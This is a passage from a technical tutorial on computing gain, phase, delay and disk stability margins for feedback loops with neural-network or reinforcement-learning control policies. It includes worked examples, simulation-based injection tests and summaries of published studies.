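Margin formulas assume that the closed loop is 1/(1 + L), but software does not always return L with this sign. MATLAB's linearization command returns the response from one side of the cut to the other, including the feedback's minus sign. MATLAB's margin function assumes negative feedback, so MathWorks negates this response before passing it to the function.

Forgetting the minus sign does not always cause an obvious failure. For the four-unit policy, the wrong sign gives −4e^(−0.2s)/(s + 1), and the software would correctly report that loop as unstable, which contradicts the simulation. But if the policy's slope were 0.5, the loop with the wrong sign would be stable with an upper gain margin of 2, whereas the true value is 17.

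The steady-state error can be used to check the sign of L. At zero frequency the four-unit loop has L(0) = 4, so S(0) = 1/(1 + 4) = 1/5, which matches the steady-state error e = r/5 found earlier. The wrong sign would give S(0) = 1/(1 − 4) = −1/3, which is impossible here because the error has the same sign as the setpoint.

### The margins of the four-unit policy

The gain of L at frequency ω is 4/√(1 + ω²). It equals 1 at ω = √15, so the gain crossover is at 3.87 rad/min. The first-order lag contributes arctan(3.87) = 75.5° of phase lag at this frequency, and the dead time contributes 0.2 × 3.87 = 0.775 radians, or 44.4°. The total is 119.9°, which leaves a phase margin of about 60°, or 1.05 radians. Dividing by the crossover frequency gives a delay margin of 0.27 minutes, about 16 seconds. This margin is in addition to the 0.2 minutes of dead time already in the model.

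The phase reaches −180° where

arctan(ω) + 0.2ω = π.

This has no closed-form solution, but a numerical solver gives ω = 8.44 rad/min. The gain there is 4/8.50 = 0.47, so the upper gain margin is 1/0.47 = 2.13, or 6.5 dB, and the lower limit is zero. The loop becomes unstable when the policy's slope exceeds 8.50. The steep part of the policy has a slope of 12, well past this limit.

At r = 0 the loop just meets the common rule of 6 dB of gain margin and 45° of phase margin. It meets the rule at r = 2 too, because the slope there is also 4, even though the policy's kink is only 0.1 away.

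Dead time makes the phase fall without limit, so it returns to the equivalent of −180° after every full turn. In the example, the next crossing is at 39.4 rad/min, with a gain margin of 9.9. The correct gain margin is the one nearest 1, but software may list the values for all crossings in an order that changes with the delay. In the forum question *How Matlab calculate MARGIN (Problem with system with time-delay)*, a user plotted the gain margin of 3/(s + 1) against a growing delay and found sudden jumps, which the user traced to the software picking the second value in the list instead of the first.

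### What sampling and computing take away

The calculation so far assumes that the policy acts continuously. If it acts at intervals of h and holds each action until the next, the action being applied is on average h/2 old. This adds a phase lag of ωh/2, as a pure delay of h/2 would. If the four-unit policy acts every 0.05 minutes, the delay margin falls by 0.025 minutes to about 0.246 minutes.

One can check this with the sampled model. Over one interval, the output keeps 95.1% of its deviation and gains 4.88% of the action that left the policy four intervals ago. This gives

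L(z) = 0.195/(z⁴(z − 0.951)), with z = e^(jωh),

and a delay margin of 0.245 minutes, so half an interval is a good approximation here. If the controller also spends a whole interval computing before it sends the action, the margins shrink further.

| | Continuous | Every 0.05 min | Every 0.05 min, one interval late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase margin | 60.1° | 54.4° | 43.3° |
| Delay margin | 0.271 min | 0.245 min | 0.195 min |
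| Upper gain margin | 2.13 | 1.89 | 1.58 |
| Critical slope | 8.50 | 7.58 | 6.33 |

The loop meets the usual rule for gain and phase margins in continuous time. It fails the gain requirement once the policy is sampled, and both requirements once the computing delay is included.

Delay margins can also be misread because MathWorks reports them in seconds for continuous-time models but in multiples of the sampling interval for sampled ones. The airframe's delay margin at the fin appears as 14.39, but dividing its phase margin by its crossover frequency gives 0.144 seconds. Running a loop with known margins is a quick way to test a whole toolchain. For Seiler and colleagues' third-order loop, MathWorks obtains a delay margin of 0.2847 seconds, which agrees with the hand calculation in the first section.

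On real hardware, the delay is often longer than half an interval. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a network that controls a pole on a moving cart 20 times a second. Half an interval would be 25 milliseconds, but the measured time from a change of setpoint to its first effect on the sensors was around 100 milliseconds, or two full cycles. Part of this delay is deliberate, because the designers chose to send each command at the end of the cycle to keep the delay constant rather than as short as possible. A constant delay is also easier to include in L.

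*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more detailed delay budget for a robot that handles objects using three cameras. Sensing takes about 30 milliseconds, processing 5, and the network another 5, so each action is about 40 milliseconds late when it leaves the computer. The policy acts 10 times a second, so holding each action until the next adds another 50 milliseconds on average, more than the three measured delays combined. The policy worked smoothly with these delays, but when the team raised the network's delay to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jittery and performed much worse. The experiment shows that tens of milliseconds can matter, but it does not give the delay margin, because performance usually becomes poor before the loop becomes unstable.

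The delay margin has to cover only the delays that are not already in L. If L includes the hold and the computing time, the delay budget compared with the margin should exclude them.

### The delay margin without a transfer function

For a policy with many states and several actions, it can be easier to find the delay margin from the earlier equation for the closed-loop poles λ when every action responds to a state that is τ old:

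det(A_s + A_N exp(−λτ) − λI) = 0.

The delay margin is the smallest τ at which one of the roots reaches the imaginary axis. Because τ delays the whole state, it delays all actions together, so a delay margin computed one loop at a time can be larger or smaller than this one.

In the four-unit example, a root on the imaginary axis has the form λ = jω. With a total delay of T minutes, the equation becomes jω = −1 − 4e^(−jωT). Comparing magnitudes gives √(1 + ω²) = 4, so ω = 3.87 rad/min, the same frequency as the gain crossover. Comparing phases gives T = 0.471 minutes. The process already has 0.2 minutes of dead time, so the loop can tolerate 0.271 minutes more, which matches the delay margin computed from L.

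Larger systems are harder because a numerical solver finds only the roots near its starting values. Izzo and colleagues obtain starting values from a Padé approximation, which replaces the exponential with a ratio of two polynomials. The simplest version is

e^(−λT) ≈ (1 − λT/2)/(1 + λT/2).

This turns the delay into a few extra states, so an ordinary eigenvalue routine can find all the roots of the approximate system. Izzo and colleagues use polynomials of order 5 for each of the quadcopter's five states, which enlarges the 5-by-5 matrix to 30-by-30. They use its eigenvalues as starting points in the search for roots of the exact equation.

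Skipping the final step can be dangerous with a low-order approximation. In the four-unit example, the first-order formula above gives a delay margin of 0.467 minutes, 72% too high, because it underestimates the phase lag. The second-order version gives 0.277 minutes, close to the true 0.271. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* points out more generally that a stability test on a Padé approximation establishes stability only for the approximate model.

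### Delay margins of the quadcopter networks

Izzo and colleagues applied this method to their 27 quadcopter networks and found delay margins that varied more than sixfold. The margins were 0.134 to 0.140 seconds for the three networks with one hidden layer and 0.022 to 0.091 seconds for the 24 deeper ones.

The networks with the longest delay margins were also the least accurate. Their average error in imitating the optimal actions was around 0.03, compared with 0.006 to 0.011 for the deeper networks. This may be because the optimal policy jumps at the target. A network that follows it more closely probably has to be steeper there, and a steeper policy usually raises the crossover frequency and shortens the delay margin. Izzo and colleagues describe the result as a choice between optimality and robustness to delay.

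Among the deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues found no clear relationship between the margins and the architecture. With three hidden layers, the delay margin was 0.022 to 0.024 seconds at every width. With nine, it was 0.091 seconds at a width of 50, 0.047 at 100 and 0.024 at 200. With six, the middle width had the largest margin. The results include only one network per architecture, and the researchers note that repeated training can produce different weights and therefore different closed-loop behaviour. Some of the variation may come from chance in training, so a designer cannot use the table to choose a depth. The results do show that a designer should compute the delay margin for each trained network instead of assuming that similar networks have similar margins.

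The root plots also show why a test with a very short delay can give false reassurance. As the delay increased from zero, the fastest-decaying roots at first became more stable, and a pair crossed into instability only at longer delays.

These margins are short for real hardware. Half of the 24 deeper networks have delay margins below the 40 milliseconds of the camera-guided robot. A drone's sensors are faster than cameras, but the comparison suggests that some of these networks could hover only with a carefully timed flight computer.

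### Recent measurements on trained policies

Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, report gain limits for 30 policies trained with four common reinforcement-learning algorithms. The policies turn or move a rigid body towards a goal. At each step the policy commands a small rotation or displacement, which the model carries out exactly. If the actuators multiply every command by a factor g, the one-step matrix near the goal becomes

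A(g) = I + g(A₀ − I),

where A₀ is the matrix for g = 1. From the eigenvalues of A(g), Tariq and colleagues found that each policy was stable for all factors from zero up to a limit between 1.67 and 2.37, or 4.5 to 7.5 dB. They checked the formula against finite differences on 300 closed loops with actuator errors, and the two agreed almost exactly.

The limits lie near 2 because the trained policies seem to remove roughly the whole error in one step when near the goal. If a policy removes exactly the whole error, so that A₀ = 0, and the actuator doubles each command, the body overshoots by the original error and the next step returns it to where it started. Any larger factor makes the error grow. The limits apply only to the model, which has no velocity or inertia, so a real vehicle that takes time to carry out a command could have smaller margins. They also assume the same gain error on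 all axes.

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, compared four learned controllers with a classical linear-quadratic controller with an integrator (LQI), using the same cost function for all five. Their second benchmark is two masses joined by a spring, with the force acting on the first mass.

| Controller | Gain margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|
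| LQI | 21.15 dB | 0.17 s |
| DDPG | 1.43 dB | 0.25 s |
| TD3 | 2.85 dB | 0.52 s |
| PPO | 1.95 dB | 0.35 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 2.45 dB | 0.48 s |

The four learned controllers have gain margins far below the usual 6 dB. An actuator only 18% stronger than modeled would destabilize the DDPG policy. But all four learned controllers tolerate more delay than the classical controller, which was the fastest of the five. Ranking the controllers by gain margin alone would therefore be wrong for a plant whose main problem is a slow network.

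On a model of an underwater vehicle, the learned controllers had larger gain margins, 13.3 to 16.5, and delay margins of 0.32 to 0.42 seconds. Agyei and colleagues then added actuator limits, disturbances and an unmodelled resonance at 15 rad/s, and the gain margins fell to between 2.8 and 7.6. The resonance alone could explain much of the drop, since it adds both gain and phase lag to L. Actuator limits do not affect a local margin if the actuator does not reach them at rest.

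Agyei and colleagues report gain margins for their chemical reactor of 1.83 to 2.51 with the learned controllers and 40 with LQI, and delay margins of 0.7 to 1.6 seconds. They define gain margins in decibels, but the reactor table does not state a unit. The loop tolerates a gain increase of 23% if 1.83 is in decibels, or 83% if it is a plain factor.

The larger uncertainty is how the margins were computed. The paper defines both through the open-loop frequency response but does not explain how it found that response with a neural network in the loop. Three of the controllers are ReLU networks with a tanh output, so linearizing them at the operating point would work. TD-MPC2 chooses each action by searching over possible future actions, so it has no simple Jacobian. Without knowing the operating point, where the loop was cut and how the response was computed, readers cannot tell whether these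 are local margins in the sense used here, and the margins are hard to compare with those of the quadcopter networks.

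## Injecting gain and delay into the nonlinear simulation

One can also find gain and delay margins by trial, multiplying the policy's action by a factor or delaying it, running the full nonlinear simulation, and searching for the value at which the loop stops settling. This test needs no Jacobian or loop transfer function, so it works even for controllers without a simple Jacobian, such as TD-MPC2. It also helps when linearizing the plant would be misleading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* includes a sticking valve, which stays still until the command has moved past a friction threshold. The valve has a slope of zero for very small commands, so a linearization would show no feedback.

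### The procedure

In the gain test, the simulation replaces the action π(o(t)) with κπ(o(t)), where κ is the factor under test. In the delay test, it uses π(o(t − d)), the action the policy computes from the observation made d seconds earlier. For a policy without memory, delaying all the observations is the same as delaying the action.

1. Find the resting state of the loop and start the simulation a little way from it.
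2. Apply the factor or delay and run the simulation.
3. Discard the first part of the run, which contains the transient.
4. Decide from the rest whether the loop has settled.
5. Repeat from other starting points and with other random seeds, and accept the value only if every run settles.
6. Bisect between a value that passes and one that fails.
7. Rerun the cases near the limit for longer.

Turchetta and colleagues used this procedure on a balancing pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. Each run lasted five seconds. They ignored the first four and called the run stable if, during the fifth, the arm stayed within 8° of its target and the pendulum within 4° of upright. A delay or gain passed only if five independent runs were all stable. With bisection, finding the limit among 64 candidate delays takes only about six rounds, or 30 runs.

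Five passes are fairly weak evidence. A setting that fails in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of passing all five. A false pass also misdirects the bisection, which then tests only larger values.

The runs have to be long because an oscillation grows slowly just past the limit. In the four-unit example at r = 2, small disturbances start to grow once the gain factor reaches 2.13. At 10% above this limit, the oscillation doubles in height every 2 minutes, or about every three swings. At 1% above it, doubling takes 19 minutes, or 26 swings. A run of ten swings can therefore locate the limit to within several percent, but not to within 1%.

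### Agreement with linear margins on a rocket

Small deviations from rest follow the linearization, so a test with small disturbances should reproduce the linear margins. If it does not, one of the two calculations probably contains a mistake, such as a wrong sign or a missing delay.

Clements made this comparison for NASA's Space Launch System in *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment*. The rocket's controller is not a neural network, but the study shows how well the test works on a large nonlinear simulation. A separate program linearized the rocket at every second of its ascent and computed the margins. Clements then modified the actuator command in the full simulation, at the point where the linear analysis breaks the loop. He raised the gain in steps of 0.2 dB, or the delay in steps of 0.02 seconds, until the rocket's rotation rate diverged.

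The rocket has both an upper and a lower gain limit. With the adaptive part of the controller switched off, the upper limits from the two methods agreed to within 0.2 dB, a single step of the search, in all three axes and at all three flight times. The lower limits differed by 0.8 to 2 dB. Instabilities at low gain mostly had frequencies below 0.1 Hz, so ten cycles usually took more than 100 seconds of the roughly 450-second simulation. They were also so small that in some cases Clements could not tell whether the rocket was unstable. In the accompanying slides, Clements recommends adding error bars to margins found this way, which would be sensible for trained policies too.

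The comparison was also harder early in the flight, when the rocket's dynamics change quickly. An extra delay takes 10 to 20 seconds to produce a visible instability, and by then the phase margin has changed. A policy that controls the heating of a batch chemical reaction would pose the same problem, because the operating point moves during the test.

The simulation also contains parts that a linear analysis may omit. The rocket's guidance system sends the controller new commands in response to the flight path, which closes a second, outer loop. This loop reduced the lower gain margin, which the linear tools had not predicted. To make the simulated margins comparable with the linear ones, Clements had to freeze the guidance commands at the start of each test.

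The adaptive part of the controller scales the gain up or down by a factor of up to about 2, so in theory it adds 6 dB to the upper gain margin. In simulation it added 3.6 to 6.0 dB without limits on how far and how fast the engines can swivel, and 3.0 to 4.8 dB with those limits. Like the adaptive controller's gain, a neural policy's gain changes with its inputs, so agreement with the linear margins for the fixed controller does not guarantee agreement for the policy.

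### A learned missile autopilot

*A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (Shin, He and Tsourdos, 2019) applied the test to an autopilot whose gains are set by a neural network. The autopilot moves the tail fins of a missile-like airframe to produce a commanded sideways acceleration, using a standard structure with three feedback loops and four gains. The network reads the angle of attack (the angle between the body and the airflow), the Mach number and the height, and outputs the four gains. The team had first tried to train a network to command the fins directly, but this worked poorly because the airframe is unstable without control.

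Linearizing this controller is possible but easy to get wrong. The fin command is a product of the gains and the measured signals, and the gains depend on the angle of attack. An analysis that freezes the gains at their resting values would miss this dependence, but the simulation includes it automatically.

Shin and colleagues placed a gain k in front of the fin actuator and raised it until the loop became unstable, which gives a gain margin of 20 log₁₀ k decibels. They then replaced the gain with a delay Δt and increased that to the limit. To convert the delay into a phase margin, they read the frequency f of the oscillation, in cycles per second, from the simulated response and calculated

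phase margin = 360 f Δt degrees.

This formula rearranges the earlier one for the delay margin. It applies because a loop at its delay limit oscillates at the gain crossover frequency. In the four-unit example, the delay limit is 0.271 minutes and the loop oscillates at 0.616 cycles per minute, so the formula gives 360 × 0.616 × 0.271 = 60.1°, the same as the linear calculation.

The formula is less reliable if the oscillation is large, because the policy's average slope and the frequency then change. It can also overstate the phase margin of a loop with several crossovers, since the crossover with the shortest delay margin may not have the smallest phase margin.

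At heights of 6, 8 and 10 km, the autopilot had a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45°, so it met the usual rule. The airframe's speed changed during each test, so, as with the rocket, the margins don't correspond to a single operating point. The team only increased the gain, so the tests did not measure the lower gain limit that the loop must also have because the airframe is unstable without control. A fin that responds too weakly could be as dangerous as one that responds too strongly.

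### Margins as a training objective on a pendulum

The test gives a number for any controller, so a training algorithm can try to improve that number. Turchetta and colleagues did this with their Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a rod upright at its end. They trained one group of controllers for reward alone. For a second group, the algorithm searched for the best trade-offs between reward and the delay margin. For a third, it did the same with reward and the lower gain margin, which measures how far the motor's action can weaken before the rod falls.

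The team trained five controllers per group in simulation and ran each one five times on the real pendulum, under four conditions. A run failed if the rod tilted by more than 20°.

| Training objective | Standard | Motor noise | Sensor noise | 2 g added to the rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% failed | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Reward and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

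The differences are large, but each percentage comes from only five controllers, and repeated runs of the same controller are not independent. The team also trained two controllers directly on the hardware, one for reward alone and one that also used the gain margin. With 9 g added to the rod, the controller trained for reward alone failed every time, while the other never failed.

Each of these controllers had four gains, not a neural network, and the gains multiplied the two angles and two angular velocities. The pendulum is also only mildly nonlinear near upright. The experiment is therefore good evidence that margins estimated from trials can help a controller move from a simulator to real hardware, but it does not test such margins on a policy whose slope changes. The procedure would be the same for a network, since it uses only the controller's inputs and outputs.

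Some controllers that appeared stable in the delay-margin runs were unstable in longer simulations, and the team discarded them. This problem is worse in optimization than in a single test, because an optimizer that compares many controllers and keeps those with the highest estimates tends to select ones whose margins the short runs overestimated. Turchetta and colleagues found that gain-margin estimates were less noisy, and suggest that this may be why the gain margin worked better than the delay margin.

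### Where to put the gain

Most actuators have limits, and the gain factor can go before or after the clip that enforces them. Suppose a heater can deliver at most 10 kW and the policy commands 6 kW. With a factor of 2 before the clip, the command becomes 12 kW and the heater delivers 10 kW. With the factor after the clip, the simulated heater delivers 12 kW. Putting the factor before the clip represents a scaling error in the command, while putting it after represents a heater more powerful than its data sheet specifies. Both placements give the same result if the action stays well inside its limits, but they can give different margins with larger disturbances.

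It also matters whether the factor multiplies the whole action or only its deviation from the resting action u₀. The second version is

u = u₀ + κ(π(o) − u₀).

Multiplying only the action's deviation from its steady value by the gain leaves the resting state unchanged, so the result is directly comparable with a linear gain margin. Multiplying the whole action usually moves the resting state, because the plant receives a different steady input. This is the more realistic test of a weak actuator, since a worn heater, for example, loses the same fraction of its steady output as of its corrections. It can also reveal instabilities that the linear margin misses.

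### Delays in whole steps

A delay does not move the resting state, but the simulator may restrict which delays one can test. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) defines an action delay by making the next state depend on the action from τ steps earlier, so τ is a whole number. If the four-unit policy acts every 0.05 minutes, its delay margin is 0.245 minutes. When tested only in whole steps, the loop is stable at a delay of four steps (0.20 minutes) and unstable at five, so the measured margin is 18% too low. Simulating the plant with a shorter time step than the policy's makes it possible to test delays of a fraction of a policy step.

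Published tests often leave larger gaps between tested values. *Boundary Fragility in Chunked Robot Manipulation and Post-Training* (2026) tests robot policies that plan several actions at a time, with corrections for movement during the delay. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the simulated loop is within its calculated stability limit, and at 200 it is outside. At the longer delay, one policy succeeded in as few as 17.2% of trials, but scaling the corrections to 0.51 of their size raised this to 93.0%. Lowering the gain can therefore help the loop tolerate more delay, but the tests place the stability limit only between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

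The valve study has the same limitation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* runs its fixed policy on a process with a time constant of 156 seconds, at delays of 5, 10, 25 and 50 seconds and more. Without the predictor, the policy works at delays below about 20 seconds and does worse beyond that. According to the paper, these results depend on the particular controller settings and are not universal delay margins. Poor tracking usually starts before instability, so the delay at which the loop becomes unstable could be well above 20 seconds.

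Sometimes none of the tested delays makes the policy fail. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, delayed the camera images by up to 300 milliseconds in a simulation of a small self-driving car, using the same network that drives the real car. The average distance from the planned path was 2.2 cm without delay. On the most sensitive route it grew from 2.5 cm to 11 or 12 cm at delays beyond 150 milliseconds, but the car never left any of the four routes. If failure means leaving the route, the delay margin is therefore more than 300 milliseconds.

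The real car may not tolerate every delay up to 300 milliseconds. Couto and colleagues stress that the result holds only at a speed of 0.15 m/s, at which the car covers less than 5 cm in that time. They also injected a constant delay, while the real one varies. Half of the measured delays from camera to motor were below 59.5 milliseconds, but 5% were above 118.7 milliseconds and the longest was 308. They delayed only the images, although the longest real delays occurred between the computer and the motors.

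### The size of the disturbance

A linear loop has the same margins for small and large disturbances, but a loop with a neural policy usually does not. In the four-unit example at r = 0, the policy's slope is 4 while the error stays within ±0.5, so a test with a disturbance that keeps the error in this range gives the linear limit of 2.13. A larger disturbance pushes the error into the steeper parts of the policy. If the error swings between −1 and +1, approximating the oscillation by a sine wave gives a limit of about 1.2. A test report should therefore state the size of the initial disturbance, and ideally give the limit for several sizes.

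A controller with a separate emergency mode can change even more abruptly. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* analyses an aircraft controller with a filter that overrides it when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. The phase margin is about 73° while the filter is inactive and 2.88° while it is active. In the active mode, a gain increase of 1.8% destabilizes the loop. An injection test that starts too close to rest to activate the filter would measure only the margins of the inactive mode.

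### Oscillations that pass as stable

The stability criterion in step 4 has to allow for noise, because a noisy loop never comes to rest. Turchetta and colleagues therefore used a box around the target. But a permanent oscillation that fits inside the box also meets this criterion, and it may wear out a valve or motor.

Waiting for the output to diverge is no better, because a clip can prevent divergence. If the four-unit policy's action is limited to ±3, the output cannot stay outside that range, however large the gain applied before the clip. The loop would keep oscillating between bounds, and a test that only checks whether the output exceeds 10 would give an unlimited gain margin.

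It is safer to measure the oscillation's amplitude in two separate stretches late in the run. If the amplitude is still falling, the loop is probably settling, and a longer run can confirm it. If it stays constant, a comparison with a run at κ = 1 that uses the same noise shows how much extra oscillation the change in gain or delay causes.

### A lower gain that destabilizes the loop

For the four-unit policy at r = 2, some reductions in gain are unsafe when the gain multiplies the whole action. The linear analysis does not predict this, because it gives an upper gain limit of 2.13 and no lower limit.

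With the factor in place, the resting error satisfies 2 − e = κu(e). While the error is below 0.5, u = 4e and therefore

e = 2/(1 + 4κ).

At κ = 1 this gives the familiar error of 0.4. As κ falls, the plant receives less input and the error rises. It reaches the kink at 0.5 when κ = 0.75. Below that, u = 12e − 4 and the resting error is

e = (2 + 4κ)/(1 + 12κ).

The policy's slope has now tripled from 4 to 12, so the effective slope is 12κ. The loop is stable up to an effective slope of 8.50, or κ = 0.709. The resting state is therefore unstable for κ between 0.709 and 0.75, and stable again below 0.709.

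| Factor κ | Error at rest | Effective slope | Resting state | Height of the lasting oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.400 | 4.00 | stable | none |
| 0.80 | 0.476 | 3.20 | stable | none |
| 0.74 | 0.502 | 8.88 | unstable | about 0.003 |
| 0.72 | 0.506 | 8.64 | unstable | about 0.007 |
| 0.70 | 0.511 | 8.40 | stable, but barely damped | none |
| 0.50 | 0.571 | 6.00 | stable | none |

A heater that loses 28% of its strength would put the loop in this band. The output would drop from 1.6 to about 1.49 and keep oscillating around that value by ±0.007, with a period of 0.74 minutes.

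The oscillation stays small because the unstable resting state lies very close to the kink. As the oscillation grows, the error begins to dip below 0.5, where the effective slope is only about 3. This lowers the average slope over a cycle, and growth stops when the average falls to 8.50. The height is largest just above κ = 0.709, where it is about 0.009, or 0.6% of the output.

*A Compendium of Hopf-Like Bifurcations in Piecewise-Smooth Dynamical Systems* (2018) lists 20 ways in which such systems with two states can start to oscillate. One is the transition seen here, in which a resting state crosses a kink and changes from a stable spiral to an unstable one. A stable oscillation appears if the attraction on the stable side is stronger than the repulsion on the other. Just below κ = 0.75, deviations in the example decay at about 3.7 per minute on the gentle side and grow at only 0.2 per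 minute on the steep side, so the attraction is much stronger. The result does not strictly apply to the example, which has dead time and therefore more than two states, but the behaviour is similar.

*Andronov-Hopf Bifurcations in Planar, Piecewise-Smooth, Continuous Flows* explains that the height of a new oscillation grows in proportion to the parameter change at a kink, whereas in a smooth system it usually grows with the square root of the change. A slight crossing is therefore much harder to notice at a kink. The paper also points to a three-dimensional example in which a resting state exactly on a kink is unstable even though the linearizations on both sides are stable. At such a point, computing a margin for each slope is not enough, and a simulation is a useful additional check.

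The small oscillation is harmless in many processes, but relying on it to stay small would be a mistake. It stays small here because the policy's slope is lower on the other side of the kink. If the resting state became unstable in a region where the slope was the same or steeper in every direction, the oscillation would grow until something else limited it, such as the actuator's range.

### What bisection can miss

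Bisection can miss the unstable band in this example, as it can in the earlier linear one, because the band lies between stable factors. The loop passes at κ = 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so someone who tested only these values could wrongly conclude that every lower gain is safe.

A sweep in small steps is more reliable. The unstable band is about 0.04 wide, or 0.5 dB, so the rocket study's 0.2 dB steps would test two factors inside it, 0.741 and 0.724. The stability criterion would still have to detect an oscillation of less than 1% of the output. At κ = 0.72, an oscillation in a run started very close to the resting state would also take about 12 minutes to double. Combining the sweep with linearization is quicker and more precise. This means solving for the new resting state at each factor, differentiating the policy there, and checking the closed-loop poles. In the example, this finds both edges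 of the band without simulation.

Delay can produce such bands too. Turchetta and colleagues assume that more delay always brings a stable loop closer to instability, which is true of many loops but not all. *Analysis of Chaos and Bifurcation in Nonlinear two-delay differential equation* (2026) gives an example that loses stability as one of its delays grows and regains it when that delay grows further. *Dynamical Models of Dyadic Interactions with Delay* (2012) describes a system that switches between stability and instability five times and is stable in three separate ranges of delay. The delay margin is the end of the first stable range, but a bisection that starts from zero and a very long delay can converge on the end of the second or third and greatly overstate the margin. Increasing the delay from zero in small steps finds the correct margin, provided the steps are shorter than the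 first unstable range.

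## Disk margins: gain and phase errors together, in one loop and in several

Real components usually have gain and phase errors at the same time. A worn valve, for example, may pass too much flow and also respond late. The classical gain and phase margins don't cover this case, because each allows for an error in only one of the two.

Seiler and colleagues use a seventh-order loop to show how much combined gain and phase errors can matter. The loop is stable for gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 and has a phase margin of 45°, so it meets the usual rule. But increasing the gain by about 10% and adding 5° of lag destabilizes it. At 2.34 rad/s, L has a magnitude of about 0.91 and lies 5° short of the negative real axis. Together the two changes move this point to −1, while either alone would miss it.

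Engineers who designed controllers by hand, using graphs, seldom met this problem because their controllers had too few adjustable parameters to produce such a curve. Seiler and colleagues warn that an automated optimizer searching a rich class of controllers may improve both classical margins while making the loop less robust to simultaneous gain and phase errors. Neural networks are a very rich class, so anyone who selects trained policies by their gain and phase margins should also compute a joint margin.

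### A disk of gain and phase errors

As before, a factor f multiplies the loop transfer function, but f can now be any complex number near 1, so it changes gain and phase together. Seiler and colleagues collect these factors in the set

D(α, σ) = { [1 + (1 − σ)δ/2] / [1 − (1 + σ)δ/2] : |δ| < α }.

Here δ is a complex number that stands for the error, and δ = 0 gives f = 1. The size α sets how large the errors can be, and the skew σ tilts the set towards gain increases (positive σ) or decreases (negative σ). Unless α is very large, the set is a disk in the complex plane. It crosses the real axis at

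γ_min = [2 − α(1 − σ)] / [2 + α(1 + σ)] and γ_max = [2 + α(1 − σ)] / [2 − α(1 + σ)],

which are the largest pure gain changes in the set.

In the balanced case, σ = 0, these two limits are reciprocals, so the gain can rise or fall by the same factor. The largest phase change is then 2 arctan(α/2). For example, α = 2/3 covers gain factors from 0.5 to 2 and phase changes up to 37°. At α = 2 the disk becomes the whole right half of the complex plane, which contains every positive gain combined with any phase change below 90°.

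The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the set. To find it, put the expression for f into the stability limit 1 + fL = 0 and clear the fraction:

1 + L = δ [(1 + σ)/2 − (1 − σ)L/2].

Dividing by 1 + L, and writing the result in terms of the sensitivity S, leaves

δ [S + (σ − 1)/2] = 1.

So at any one frequency, the smallest destabilizing δ has magnitude 1/|S + (σ − 1)/2|. The smallest over all frequencies is the disk margin,

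α = 1 / max |S(jω) + (σ − 1)/2|.

No factor inside this disk can destabilize the loop, and at least one on its edge does.

The formula is valid only if the loop is stable. At r = 3 the four-unit loop is unstable, but a script that applies the formula directly still returns an α of 0.30. MATLAB's function for this calculation, *diskmargin*, returns zero for an unstable loop. Both *diskmargin* and MATLAB's function for classical margins use the negative-feedback convention.

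### Skew and the maximum sensitivity

At a skew of +1, the formula becomes α = 1/max|S|, the shortest distance from the Nyquist curve to −1. Process engineers call max|S| the maximum sensitivity, Ms, and often tune controllers to a chosen value of it. That value sets a disk margin of 1/Ms, which guarantees stability for gain factors from Ms/(Ms + 1) to Ms/(Ms − 1) and for phase changes up to 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)). Skogestad and Postlethwaite's limit of 2 on Ms therefore guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.67 to 2 and for phase changes up to 29°, almost the same as the gain margin of 2 and phase margin of 30° that they accept.

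At a skew of −1, f is 1 + δ, so its values form a disk centred on 1, and α = 1/max|T|. The gain can then rise or fall by the same absolute amount. Svedlund and colleagues' limit of 1.7 on |S| for their servo motor guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.63 to 2.43, and their limit of 1.3 on |T| guarantees it from 0.23 to 1.77. Together, the two limits cover the range from 0.23 to 2.43.

Each disk also corresponds to a region of the Nyquist plot that the curve of L must avoid. The condition 1 + fL ≠ 0 is the same as L ≠ −1/f, so this region consists of the values of −1/f. It is a disk that contains −1 and crosses the real axis at −1/γ_min and −1/γ_max. At the disk margin, the curve just touches it. The disk is centred at −1 when the skew is +1. Other skews shift the centre, so the curve may touch the disk at a different frequency.

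Values of α at different skews are not comparable, because the same α describes a different range of gains at each skew. MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins* shows that an α of 0.5 means gain factors from 0.33 to 1.4 at a skew of −2, 0.6 to 1.67 at 0, and 0.71 to 3 at +2. It recommends the balanced case, a skew of 0, unless the gain is likely to err mostly in one direction. For the third-order loop from the first section, a skew of −2 gives the largest guaranteed phase change, nearly 30°, but the same disk allows a gain increase of less than 3 dB. If the gain rises by 4 dB, the loop tolerates less than 15° of phase change.

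### The disk margin of the four-unit policy

For the four-unit policy at r = 0, the balanced disk margin is 0.64. The critical frequency, where |S − 1/2| peaks, is 7.0 rad/min. This margin guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.52 to 1.94, or for phase changes up to 35°. The other two skews give slightly different guarantees.

| Skew | α | Guaranteed gain factors | Guaranteed phase change | Critical frequency |
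|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.83 | 0.17 to 1.83 | 49° | 6.2 rad/min |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.52 to 1.94 | 35° | 7.0 rad/min |
| +1 | 0.49 | 0.67 to 1.97 | 28° | 7.2 rad/min |

The classical margins are larger, with gain factors from 0 to 2.13 and a phase margin of 60°, because the disk has to fit inside the stable region in every direction at once. The last row corresponds to an Ms of 2.03, just above the recommended limit.

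The disk also gives the phase change that remains safe after a gain change. In the balanced case, a gain factor γ leaves room for a phase change φ with

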